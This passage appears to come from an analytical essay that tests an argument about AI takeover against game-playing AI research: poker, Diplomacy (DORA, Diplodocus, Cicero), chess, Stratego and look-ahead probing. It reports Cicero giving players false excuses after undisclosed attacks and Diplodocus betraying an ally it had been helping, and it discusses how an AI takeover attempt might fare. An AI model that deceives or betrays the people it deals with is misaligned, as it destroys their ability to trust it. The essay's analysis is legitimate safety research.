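AlphaHoldem (2022) is evidence on the other side, since it doesn't search. It is a neural network that takes the cards and the betting so far and outputs an action. It learnt by playing against a league of its own past versions, in which stronger versions replaced weaker ones. *SpinGPT* (Maugin and Cazenave, 2025) lists several programs' results against Slumbot, the winner of the last annual computer poker competition, held in 2018. AlphaHoldem beat Slumbot by 112 ± 16 mbb/hand over 100,000 hands. ReBeL, which does search, won by 45 ± 10. GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that computes its strategy during play, won by 194 ± 41 over 150,000 hands, according to Provost and colleagues, who work for the company that makes it.

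Search is therefore not essential for beating a strong program. But Slumbot doesn't change its strategy when it loses, so these matches don't show how AlphaHoldem would fare against four professionals who shared what they learned about its play. A network could beat Slumbot by a wide margin and still have a weakness that a person would find in a week.

### Language models at the table

Provost and colleagues had general-purpose language models play 5,000 hands each against the poker program GTO Wizard AI. The models received a written description of each hand and had no tools. The best, GPT-5.3, lost 160 mbb/hand. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 204, and GPT-4 lost 1,362, more than twice the 646 lost by a simple program that folded whenever it faced a bet. The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.3 took less than three years.

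Some of the losses come from misreading the cards, which has little to do with anticipating opponents. GPT-5.3 misread about 2 per cent of its hands, usually by confusing cards of the same suit with cards of different suits. In one hand, Claude Opus 4.6 held three fours but reasoned as though it had a king and a queen.

The models' predictability is more relevant to the argument. Provost and colleagues found that the models reason about how to play the hand they hold and seem to ignore what their actions reveal. When an opponent raised before any shared cards appeared, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent would know to fold. GTO Wizard AI plays close to equilibrium and doesn't adjust to individuals, so the benchmark doesn't penalise a model for being predictable, just as somebody who always plays rock breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random.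 Against people who adapted, the models would probably do worse than their scores suggest.

In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) gave language models advice from a library written by experienced players. Ordinary software classifies the situation from the cards and the betting, selects the relevant advice, and rules out actions that are unreasonable according to that advice. The language model chooses among the rest. The figures below are losses to GTO Wizard AI in mbb/hand, plus or minus one standard error.

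| Player | Plain prompt | With expert rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 132 ± 25 | 57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 ± 44 | 80 ± 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 170 ± 28 | 87 ± 64 |
| The rules without a language model | n/a | 132 ± 19 |

The losses fell by 49 to 61 per cent, and all three models lost less than the 194 that Slumbot lost to the same program. The evidence is weaker for Claude Opus 4.7, whose improvement is within the range of chance, and for Claude Opus 4.6, for which Provost and colleagues give an uncertainty about twice the one shown here. GPT-5.5 and the rules each lost 132 on their own, so the combination seems to be better than either. However, the version without a language model always took the first action the rules allowed, which is a crude way of using them, so its result may understate how good the rules are.

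The people who wrote the rules had studied the output of equilibrium programs. The model at the table didn't search through possible replies, but the rules contained some of what those programs had found by searching earlier. A planner could benefit in the same way from good advice drawn from earlier contests, if its own contest was similar enough.

SpinGPT shows how little it takes to break that similarity. Maugin and Cazenave trained a small language model on 320,000 decisions that Maugin had made as a professional, in three-player tournaments where everyone starts with 25 big blinds. They then played it against Slumbot with 200 big blinds each. It lost heavily at first because it kept betting all its chips, which is often right with 25 big blinds but a serious mistake with 200. After they replaced its all-in bets with smaller ones by hand, it won by 134 ± 129 mbb/hand over 30,000 hands.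 The rules were the same and nobody was trying to surprise the model, but it still took a human to notice the problem.

In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) let a model consult a solver, a program that computes equilibrium play. They used two simpler games, limit hold'em, which restricts bet sizes, and Leduc hold'em, which has six cards and two betting rounds. Eight unaided models, including GPT-4o and o4-mini, all lost to equilibrium programs, though some beat weaker programs. The models often described a sensible plan and then did something else, which the researchers call a knowing-doing gap.

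Training a small model to imitate expert reasoning improved its explanations more than its results. When the same model was trained to call a solver, it finished only 3 chips behind the equilibrium program in Leduc hold'em and 5 behind in limit hold'em. Each pairing played 100 games, so small differences mean little, but this approach worked far better than the alternatives. Step 7 covers only language models on their own, and here adding a separate program removed most of the weakness.

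### What modelling the opponent adds

Equilibrium play wins less against bad players than a strategy that exploits their mistakes. To measure the difference, Murgoci and colleagues extended AlphaHoldem's design into a program called AlphaExploitem, which also receives a record of every earlier hand against the same opponent. It trained against its own past versions and against deliberately flawed players, such as one that nearly always raises and one that nearly always folds.

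In Leduc hold'em, the trained program won 1.10 big blinds per hand from these flawed players, but only 0.54 when the researchers hid the earlier hands from it. Against flawed players that it hadn't met in training, it won 1.16 with the earlier hands and 0.52 without them. So about half its winnings came from watching each opponent, and its results against the new players show that it had learnt to recognise general types of mistake. It won the most from reckless players, while cautious ones gave it little to exploit. It roughly broke even against an equilibrium player.

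AlphaExploitem doesn't search, so any predictions it makes about its opponents are implicit in its network. It also adapts its play to the opponents it faces, which Libratus and Pluribus hardly did.

The test opponents were easy to model, though. Nearly all of them followed a fixed rule, and the only one that varied in the three-card game switched between two fixed styles every 50 hands. None tried to fool the program by playing badly for an hour and then changing. Libratus's designers avoided exploitation because of that danger, and Murgoci and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how their program copes with opponents who change. The result still matters for takeover, because a planner in a weak position would depend on its opponents' mistakes.

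### Why poker allows it

Heads-up poker is a counterexample to step 4 if anticipating countermoves means predicting the people one is playing against. Libratus kept almost no model of the professionals it beat, even though they adapted to it every day. Its strategy left them little to exploit whatever they did, and it worked out responses to bets it hadn't prepared for. If step 4 means only that somebody or something must have considered the possible replies, poker is consistent with it, since CFR does little besides consider them.

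Several features of poker make such a strategy possible to find and worth having. Both players know the fixed rules, so a program can practise against itself in an exact copy of the real game. A planner can't practise against a copy of human society, and people who feel threatened can change the rules. Heads-up players also have strictly opposed interests and take turns acting first, so a strategy that can't lose on average secures at least a draw, and opponents' mistakes turn the draw into a win. An AI attempting a takeover would start from a much worse position than a draw.

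Poker also lets a small advantage add up over many hands. The margin and significance of Libratus's victory imply that the result of a single hand varied by something like 14 big blinds, about a hundred times the average gain per hand. On those figures, a player as good as Libratus would be ahead of its human opponents about 54 per cent of the time after 100 hands and about 85 per cent after 10,000. Poker players can keep playing after losing a hand, but an AI might well get no second chance after a failed takeover attempt.

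Pluribus won without the two-player guarantee, which suggests that some of this carries over to larger groups. But poker's rules forbid players to team up against another player or to offer someone a share of the pot to change sides. No such rules apply in a takeover, or in Diplomacy, where making and breaking alliances is most of the game.

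## What do Diplomacy programs show?

Diplomacy is a board game set in Europe in the years before the First World War. Seven players each control a power such as France or Turkey and compete for 34 supply centres on a map of 75 provinces. Each centre maintains one army or fleet, and a player who holds 18 centres wins. Each turn, players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time.

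All units are equally strong, so an army can't push another out of a province without the support of a second unit, which may belong to another player. Everyone starts with only three or four units, so hardly anybody gets far without help from a neighbour. Before each turn, the players talk in private and make promises, which no rule obliges them to keep. A variant called no-press or Gunboat Diplomacy bans talking, so players have to show their intentions through their orders, for example by supporting a neighbour's army that is in no danger.

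Diplomacy is closer to contested politics than poker is, since players can gang up on a leader, change sides and hold grudges. In Diplomacy, an equilibrium strategy gives a player no guarantee, just as it gave Carol none against Ann and Bob. Like poker, though, Diplomacy has fixed rules, and its players start in roughly equal positions.

When a game ends without a winner, a common scoring method squares each player's number of centres and divides it by the sum of all the players' squares. If the players hold 10, 8, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1 centres, the leader scores 100/230, or 43 per cent, and the player with 3 centres scores 4 per cent. Seven equally good players would average 14.3 per cent each, which is the baseline for the results below.

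### Self-play without people

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program that learnt only by playing against itself. A player often has more than 10²⁰ legal combinations of orders, so DORA can't consider them all. One neural network proposes promising combinations for every player, and a second estimates how good the resulting position would be for each player. DORA then uses a regret method, like those of the poker programs, to calculate an approximate equilibrium among the proposals. It simulates only one turn and relies on the second network's estimate for everything after that.

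The researchers first trained DORA on a two-player version with the same map and rules, in which France fights Austria. Top human players of this version could practise against the program as often as they liked before the scored games. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73 per cent as France, the harder side. Adjusted to remove some of the luck, its average was 78 per cent.

However, the researchers trained another program solely to beat a fixed version of DORA, and it won about 90 per cent of the games. The human players had evidently not found the weaknesses it exploited.

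The results were very different with seven players. In each test, one copy of a program played against six copies of another. SearchBot, an earlier program, also simulates one turn but uses networks trained on human games.

| Single program | Six opponents | Score of the single program |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | A second DORA, from a separate training run | 7.5% |
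| The second DORA | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA was very strong among copies of itself but slightly below average among programs that play somewhat like people. The last two rows matter most because the two DORAs had the same design and training method and differed only in their random starting point, yet each did badly among copies of the other.

Bakhtin and colleagues explain this by the need to coordinate. Suppose England and France both have a unit next to Belgium, where a German army is standing. If one moves in and the other supports the move, the one that moves takes Belgium. If both move or both support, the German army stays. There are therefore two equilibria, one where England moves and one where France does. A self-play program may settle on "England moves" by accident early in training, and all its copies will do the same. If its ally expects France to move, their attack will fail every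 time.

DORA later also played against people in a no-press tournament, where it averaged 13 per cent over 50 games and came 32nd out of 43. Three expert players reviewed some of its play without knowing which program had played which games. One noticed that as Turkey it repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack, and thought it made no allowance for vindictiveness. Another complained that it attacked too many neighbours at once, without considering that this would turn them against it. DORA did anticipate replies, since it calculated an equilibrium every turn, but it expected its opponents to reply as other copies of DORA would.

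This is the clearest evidence so far for step 4. The same method beat top players when it faced one opponent with strictly opposed interests, and failed when it faced six who might help or hinder it. The larger game is harder in other ways too, but difficulty alone wouldn't explain why DORA beat SearchBot decisively when the other five players were also DORA, yet fell behind SearchBot when it was the only DORA in the game.

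### Anchoring plans to human play

Training a network to predict people's orders from records of human games, then letting it play, only partly solves the problem. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that such networks are weaker than the players they imitate in games that need complex planning. Improving an imitating network through self-play doesn't fully work either, because the program gradually drifts away from human habits.

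Their solution, called piKL, keeps the imitating network as an anchor and charges the program for moving away from it. Each player i is assumed to maximise

U = u(π, others) − λ · D(π ‖ τ).

Here π is the player's mixture of possible orders, u is the player's expected score against the others' mixtures, and τ is the mixture that the imitating network predicts. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a)) over all orders a. It is zero if the two mixtures are identical, and it rises as π favours orders that people seldom give. λ sets the size of the penalty for departing from human habits.

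If Q(a) is the expected score from order a, the best mixture gives each order a probability proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ). As an invented example, suppose your neighbour can either leave you alone or attack. According to the imitating network, people in this position attack 10 per cent of the time, but attacking would add 0.02 to the neighbour's expected score. The prediction then depends on λ as follows:

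| λ | Predicted chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| Very large | 10% |
| 0.1 | 12% |
| 0.01 | 45% |
| 0.001 | Nearly 100% |

A large λ describes a player who acts mostly from habit, and a small λ describes one who acts mostly on calculation. Q depends on what the other players are likely to do, so the program repeatedly adjusts all seven players' mixtures until they settle.

A little search can also improve predictions of human play. In chess, Jacob and colleagues found that adding search to a network that predicts strong amateurs' moves raised its accuracy from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent, presumably because strong players also look ahead. In no-press Diplomacy, piKL predicted people's orders as accurately as the imitation network did and played much better.

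*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes Diplodocus, a program that builds this into self-play. People differ in how calculating they are, so Diplodocus draws each player's λ at random from four values between 0.0001 and 0.1. When it chooses its own orders, it uses the smallest value, except on the opening turn, when it stays closer to human habits. It therefore models the other players as behaving roughly like people, while hardly restricting itself to human play. Like DORA, it simulates a single turn, considering up to 30 likely combinations of orders for each player.

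Two versions of Diplodocus played in the tournament that DORA also entered. The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants, from beginners to experts, with one program and six people in every game. Training kept the "High" version of Diplodocus closer to human play than the other version. BRBot, included for comparison, was trained to do as well as possible against players who behave exactly as the imitating network predicts. The ranking covers everyone who played at least five games, and the uncertainty is one standard error.

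| Program | Rank out of 43 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3 |

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the margins of error are too large to prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or even clearly better than BRBot. But in a much larger set of games between programs, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28 and 29 per cent, and BRBot scored 18 per cent. The researchers suggest that BRBot learnt to rely on blunders that the imitating network makes but people mostly don't. Libratus's designers had faced the same danger in poker.

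The experts' opinions were more mixed than the scores. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program, but one called Diplodocus-Low very weak and another called it very strong. One said that Diplodocus-High was bad at adapting, because when a player declined an alliance, it would often keep proposing the same one instead of looking for another.

The tournament's format also protected the programs. Players knew that each game contained a program but not which power it controlled. The organisers hid this partly because the people might otherwise have united against the program as an easy choice of first target. Diplodocus was therefore good at handling people who treated it as one more rival. An AI system caught attempting a takeover would face people with an obvious reason to unite, and nobody has tested how Diplodocus would do in that position.

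### Cicero, turn by turn

Cicero, also from Meta, plays the full game, including the conversations. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, published in December 2022, describe how it combines a language model with a planner. The language model had 2.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The researchers trained it on text from the internet and then on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 online games. On each turn Cicero goes through these steps:

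1. It predicts every player's orders from the position on the board and the conversations so far. If Italy has just agreed to help Austria into Bohemia, for example, the prediction for Italy changes.
2. A planner adjusts these predictions by weighing how good each order would be for the player against how likely a person would be to give it, as in piKL.
3. The planner chooses the orders that do best for Cicero against the adjusted predictions.
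4. For each player it might write to, Cicero picks a set of orders it would like that player to give. It considers only orders that would benefit the player or that the player seems likely to give anyway, and takes the one that is best for Cicero.
5. The language model writes messages that fit these two sets of orders, which the researchers call intents. If Cicero plans to move into Bulgaria with a neighbour's support, the message might ask the neighbour for that support.
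6. Filters throw out messages that are nonsensical, inconsistent with the plan or strategically harmful.

Cicero recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message. When time runs out, it gives the orders from its latest plan.

Cicero's planner explicitly simulates only one turn. It passes a combination of orders to a simulator, which works out the resulting position, and a neural network scores that position. Cicero's messages can refer to later turns, but its intentions for those turns come from a model that imitates people, not from the planner. Any longer strategy has to come from the scoring network, which learnt through self-play which positions tend to turn out well. A penalty for departing from human behaviour kept that self-play close to the way people play.

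Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022 and sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was more than double the human players' average, and it ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game.

The language model could not have done this alone. Experts judged unfiltered messages that it wrote in 126 situations. When the model saw only the conversation, 62 per cent of its messages were consistent with the state of the board, compared with 87 per cent when it also received the board and the planned orders. This supports the sceptics' complaint that language models lose track of the world, at least for a small model in 2022, but the remedy was to have ordinary software supply the missing information.

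Diplodocus offers a rough comparison for judging how much of Cicero's success came from negotiation. Its better version averaged 27 per cent in the no-press tournament, which left the six people about 12 per cent each. Like Cicero, it scored more than twice as much as its human opponents, but it did so without communicating with them. The players and perhaps the scoring were different, so the similarity between the two results may be partly coincidence. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan and colleagues examined the question directly by having people play about two dozen games with Cicero. They concluded that it consistently outplayed people through strategy but was poor at deceiving and persuading them.

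Conversation still matters. In the full game, the other players coordinate by message, and a player who never answered would soon look like a good target. Cicero's messages probably served mainly to keep it on good enough terms with them for its tactics to work.

### What it was like to play them

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects researchers' accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems. One contributor, Markus Zijlstra, is an expert Diplomacy player who helped develop Cicero and played against Diplodocus. His account is anecdotal and he isn't a neutral witness, but he describes things that the scores can't show.

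Diplodocus often played Germany, traditionally a land power, with a mainly naval force. Fleets are of little use in defending Germany, so this left its western border open to France. Most French players could have attacked but didn't, because they thought a Germany full of fleets was no threat to them. The strategy depended on predicting that people would react this way, and it would have worked badly against players who had learnt to expect it.

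In another game, Zijlstra was Austria and Diplodocus was Italy. Early on, Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres, which players of Gunboat Diplomacy often treat as an act of war. It then built two fleets, which he took as a sign that it did not plan to attack him, and repeatedly supported his units when they didn't need it. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

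Diplodocus may not have planned this betrayal, though it looks like a small treacherous turn prepared several moves in advance. The program simulates only one turn at a time, and one of the tournament's experts remarked that Diplodocus-Low seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn. It may have supported Zijlstra's units because positions with a friendly Austria tend to score well, and attacked him later because the new position offered a better score. The program need not have represented the betrayal while it was being friendly, although the effect on Zijlstra was the same as if it had. This is implicit anticipation of the kind described earlier, with the foresight in the scoring network rather than in the search.

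Cicero's most effective trick arose in a similar way. Its messages had to fit its real plans, so it generally didn't lie about what it was going to do. When it planned to attack a player, its candidate messages revealed this, the filter rejected them all as damaging, and the player heard nothing. On the next turn Cicero often apologised, saying it had not seen the player's message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra supposes it learned this from human games, in which people often say such things after a silence. Players frequently accepted the excuse and went on cooperating, unless Cicero used it on the same person more than once.

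The excuse was false, although the researchers had designed Cicero to be honest about its plans. Cicero didn't have to invent a way to calm a wronged ally, because thousands of people had already calmed one in the games it learnt from. A similar reply was good enough, since the ally was reacting as allies usually do.

People adjusted as well. Zijlstra noticed that Diplodocus, when attacked, would give up provinces that humans regard as vital and move into areas that were easier to defend. In one game it abandoned all of England, later recaptured it and finished in a very strong position. He now heads for safe areas such as Scandinavia and Iberia when he is in trouble, and says this helped him match the program's results for a long time in one tournament. He hasn't adopted the naval Germany, although he suspects it would improve his average, because he dislikes letting a whole game depend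 on one ally's goodwill. He adjusted by copying the program's strengths, and doesn't describe a reliable way of beating it.

### How much simulation did it take?

Every successful program here needed a model of how people behave, though more of people in general than of particular opponents. Diplodocus assigned everyone the same range of λ values and didn't study individuals, although Cicero's predictions took account of what each player had said. It is harder to judge whether explicit simulation is necessary, since DORA, Diplodocus and Cicero all simulated one turn.

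The 2021 study isolated the effect of search by comparing two programs that had the same kind of network and were both trained on human games, but only one of which searched. Against six copies of DipNet, an older program that imitates people without searching, the program without search scored 23 per cent and the one with search scored 48. Simulating just one turn roughly doubled the score, perhaps because orders in Diplomacy are simultaneous and most of the difficulty lies in guessing what the other six players are about to do.

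Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, removed the search during play. They trained Llama 3, a general-purpose language model with 8 billion parameters, to play the no-press game by choosing an order for one unit at a time. The training data came from games played by DipNet, in which they used piKL search, with DipNet as the human-like anchor, to calculate how good various orders were. They estimate that they needed 1.5 per cent as much data as Cicero.

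In a group of programs that all played without search, DipLLM averaged 23.0 per cent and Cicero 20.8. Xu and colleagues report that DipLLM, still without search, also won more than its share of games against six copies of Cicero that did use it, however much they searched. The games had no conversation, so they didn't test Cicero's ability to negotiate.

In a further test, a little search during play raised DipLLM's score from 16.7 to 20.2 per cent, although the paper is inconsistent about whether the opponent was Cicero or DipNet. Search during play therefore still helped a network that had already been trained on search results. That training also means that the simulation was done beforehand, much as it was for the expert rules in poker. DipLLM is evidence against the claim that a planner must simulate replies at the moment of decision, but not against the claim that simulation must happen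 at some point.

General-purpose language models did much worse without such training. Xu and colleagues ran no-press games between DipLLM and three of them:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| DipLLM | 60.7% |
| OpenAI's o3-mini | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.7% |

The two models that reason at length before answering did far better than GPT-4o, which doesn't. This may be a sign that simulation helps, since reasoning in words can include working through what the other powers might do, but the models differ in other ways too. All three are also old by now. The base model's score depended heavily on how it was asked for its orders. Without extra training, it scored 0.2 per cent against six copies of DipNet when it had to choose all its orders at once and 9.9 per cent when it chose them one by one. With the training, it scored 29.4 per cent.

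Diplodocus and Cicero relied on a large record of human play, but nearly every position they met after the opening was new, because a turn has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders. The imitating networks still worked because people's habits carry over from one position to another. Players tend to defend their home centres, repay support and resent betrayal. As in chess, most new positions could be handled without new methods.

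How far this applies to a takeover depends on whether people would keep the same habits after discovering that an AI system was trying to take control. The players in those records were fighting for a draw or a better score, and they could start another game afterward. There is no comparable record of people defending control over their own future against a machine.

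## Can a trained network anticipate replies without searching?

Step 5 of the argument is that anticipating countermoves requires explicit simulation. The most direct evidence against this comes from networks that beat strong human players while choosing each action from the current situation, without working through any replies. The Diplomacy program DipLLM also played well without search, but only after it had trained on the results of search.

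### Playing from a policy alone

In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions in both games of a match at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map for about 45 minutes. Its network read the state of the game several times a second and output an action each time, without simulating what the other team might do next. OpenAI had trained it on what it estimated to be 45,000 years of self-play. The match used only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters, which made it simpler than the champions' usual game. OpenAI then opened the program to the public, and it won 99.4 per cent of more than 7,000 games.

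DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a war game in which players build up armies in real time and see only part of the map. In January 2019 DeepMind announced that it had beaten two professionals 5–0 each, though one of them won a later live game. By October a newer version ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players on the game's public server. AlphaStar learnt first by imitating recorded human games and then by playing in a league of programs, some of which existed only to exploit weaknesses in the main ones. It therefore faced opponents that adapted to its play throughout this second stage of training.

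A policy can respond to an opponent without simulating one, because its input includes the opponent's actions so far. A goalkeeper who dives left whenever he sees a certain run-up is doing this.

Stratego is a harder case because each player hides the identities of their 40 pieces from the other. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, which learnt the game by self-play and used no search. DeepNash played people on the online platform Gravon, where it ranked third, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

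*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) argues that this result overstates DeepNash's strength. DeepNash won 42 of the 50 games that counted, but most strong players had already left Gravon. Its opponents also didn't know that they were facing a program, or that its strategy was fixed and they could safely use the same trick twice. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who played it beat it. Sokota and colleagues built a rival program, so they aren't neutral, but the championship results support their view. DeepNash played at an expert level but wasn't better than the best people.

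A more recent network has done better in a simpler game. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a policy for an online war game in seven days on four graphics chips. The policy beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder. The longer match gave a top player 256 games to find a weakness.

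### Chess without search

Chess is a demanding test for a network that doesn't search through the opponent's replies, because missing a single reply can lose the game immediately. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish, a leading chess program that does search, to estimate the winning chances after every legal move in positions from 10 million human games. This took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing and produced 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained a network to predict the estimates. During a game, the network scores each legal move and the program plays the one with the highest score. It doesn't work out the position after the move or the opponent's possible replies.

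The largest version reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Memory can't explain this, because fewer than 15 per cent of the positions in a sample of new games had appeared in training, and most of those came from the first few moves. In a set of 10,000 puzzles, only 1.3 per cent of the starting positions had appeared in training, but the network solved 95.4 per cent of the puzzles, getting every move right.

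Stockfish searched chess positions in advance, and the network learnt to predict what Stockfish would find. Ruoss and colleagues call this amortised planning, by analogy with a cost that a firm spreads over many years.

The network is weak at finishing games it has almost won. Several moves may score close to 100 per cent, and it keeps no record of its earlier choices, so it can start on one way of winning, switch to another and make no progress. The researchers therefore let Stockfish choose among the best moves in such positions, so the rating of 2895 includes a little help from search.

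Against other programs, the network's rating was only 2299. That may be partly because programs play on in lost positions where people resign, and because programs and people on Lichess rarely play each other, which makes their ratings hard to compare. But a chess master who looked at some of the games thought the network made occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more severely than people do.

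Networks from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project, have become stronger since. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes a recent one as near-superhuman without search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) shows an earlier one handling a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side can never break down. To prove that a fortress holds, a search might have to follow the attacker's attempts for a very long time. The network found the only move that saved the game and evaluated the position as a draw. This is one selected example, but it suggests that a trained network can sometimes account for more replies than a search could list.

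### What search adds

Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament in which DeepMind's AlphaZero and a network from Leela each played with and without search. The table gives their ratings on a common scale. The middle column shows ratings when the program evaluates the position after each of its own legal moves but examines no replies. The last column shows ratings when it runs 400 simulations before each move.

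| Network | Policy alone | Judges each next position | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

By the usual rating formula, a player rated d points above an opponent should score a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the game points. Leela with search is rated 566 points above its own policy, so it should score about 96 per cent against that policy. AlphaZero with search should score about 98 per cent against its own policy.

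The gap was even larger in Go, where DeepMind rated its 2017 program AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. Yet without search, AlphaGo Zero was nearly as strong as the program that used search to beat the European champion in 2015.

The strongest chess programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 computer-chess ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, both with search. This evidence supports a weaker claim than step 5, namely that simulation makes a planner much better at handling replies. A planner without it would therefore be at a disadvantage against people whose AI tools could simulate.

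In Stratego, Sokota and colleagues measured a smaller gain. Their program, Ataraxos, learns a policy by self-play and then searches during play:

1. A second network guesses the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program draws many possible arrangements from its guesses.
2. For each move it is considering, the program plays the game forward up to 40 ply from these arrangements, using its own policy for both sides.
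3. It shifts its choice towards the moves that turned out well, with a penalty for straying far from the original policy.

This takes about 1.26 seconds a move, compared with 0.004 for the policy alone, and raises the rating from 2095 to 2218. A 123-point lead corresponds to scoring about 67 per cent. Sokota and colleagues warn that ratings understate some differences in Stratego, because good players must randomise and so sometimes lose to weaker ones.

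Removing the penalty in the last step lowered the rating to 1733, far below the policy without any search. The researchers think the search then adapted to quirks that the network playing the imaginary opponent had and other opponents didn't. The same thing happened in one of Brown and Sandholm's poker experiments, when the search assumed the wrong opponent.

With search, Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer had time to prepare between games, earned extra money for each win or draw, and knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him.

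The search wasn't ready when the matches began in Barrage, a shorter version of the game, so the policy and the search can be compared against the same person. Each series had 50 games.

| Program | Opponent | Won | Lost | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | World number 4 | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Policy alone | World number 3 | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Policy alone | Niemeijer, world number 1 | 26 | 21 | 3 |
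| With search | Niemeijer | 31 | 14 | 5 |

With so few games, the improvement against Niemeijer could be luck, although he had the advantage of 50 earlier games against a similar program. The policy's narrow lead over him could also be luck. Its wins against the other two, which it achieved without simulating any replies during play, are harder to dismiss.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

A network that doesn't search in the ordinary sense might still look ahead internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested this on one of Leela's networks, using only its policy, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network represents each of the 64 squares by a list of numbers, called activations, and updates these lists in 15 layers before it gives a probability for every legal move.

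The researchers needed positions where looking ahead matters, so they started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to take it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move, even though the rook hasn't moved there yet.

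To find out, the researchers made a slightly altered copy of each position, for example by moving one piece, in which the strong network preferred a different move. Then, using a technique called activation patching, they ran the network on the original position but replaced one square's activations in one layer with those from the altered copy. When they did this in a middle layer for the square of White's later move, the average effect was equivalent to cutting the probability of the right first move from 50 per cent to 13 per cent.

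As a control, they did the same to every other square except the altered one and the one where the first move lands. The most influential of these 61 squares had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50 per cent to about 37 per cent.

They also found a component that often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one of its numbers to zero had an effect at least equivalent to the probability of the correct move falling from 50 per cent to 18 per cent. The network has about 1.5 million such numbers. Setting the component's other 4,095 numbers to zero had much less effect.

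Finally, they trained a probe, a small model that reads information out of a network's activations, to predict White's later move. It was right 92 per cent of the time. The same kind of probe was right only 15 per cent of the time on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself.

This look-ahead covers three ply: a move, the reply and the next move. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces as far as the seventh ply, where they were weak. In positions with two roughly equal lines of play, disturbing the later move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other, which suggests that it takes both into account.

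The evidence is weakest on the opponent's replies, which matter most for step 5. In both studies, disturbing the square of a reply had little direct effect unless one of the network's own moves used the same square. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles were usually obvious. Still, Cruz's probes partly decoded the replies from the activations. White's rook move in the example gives checkmate only after Black's capture, so a network that represents the rook move has in some way taken the capture into account.

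Jenner and colleagues chose difficult positions, so they don't claim that the network looks ahead in all positions. Cruz can't rule out that it is doing sophisticated pattern matching. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analysis on puzzles that the network fails, and concludes that its learned preferences can override its look-ahead.

### Plans in a puzzle with no opponent

The clearest evidence of a plan inside a network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push may make a level impossible to solve.

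Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learnt the game from rewards alone, without being given a model of how the game works. They trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the next box would leave it. Together, these predictions map the route the network is going to take. Probes given the network's activations did far better than probes given only the level, so the network had worked out much of the route itself.

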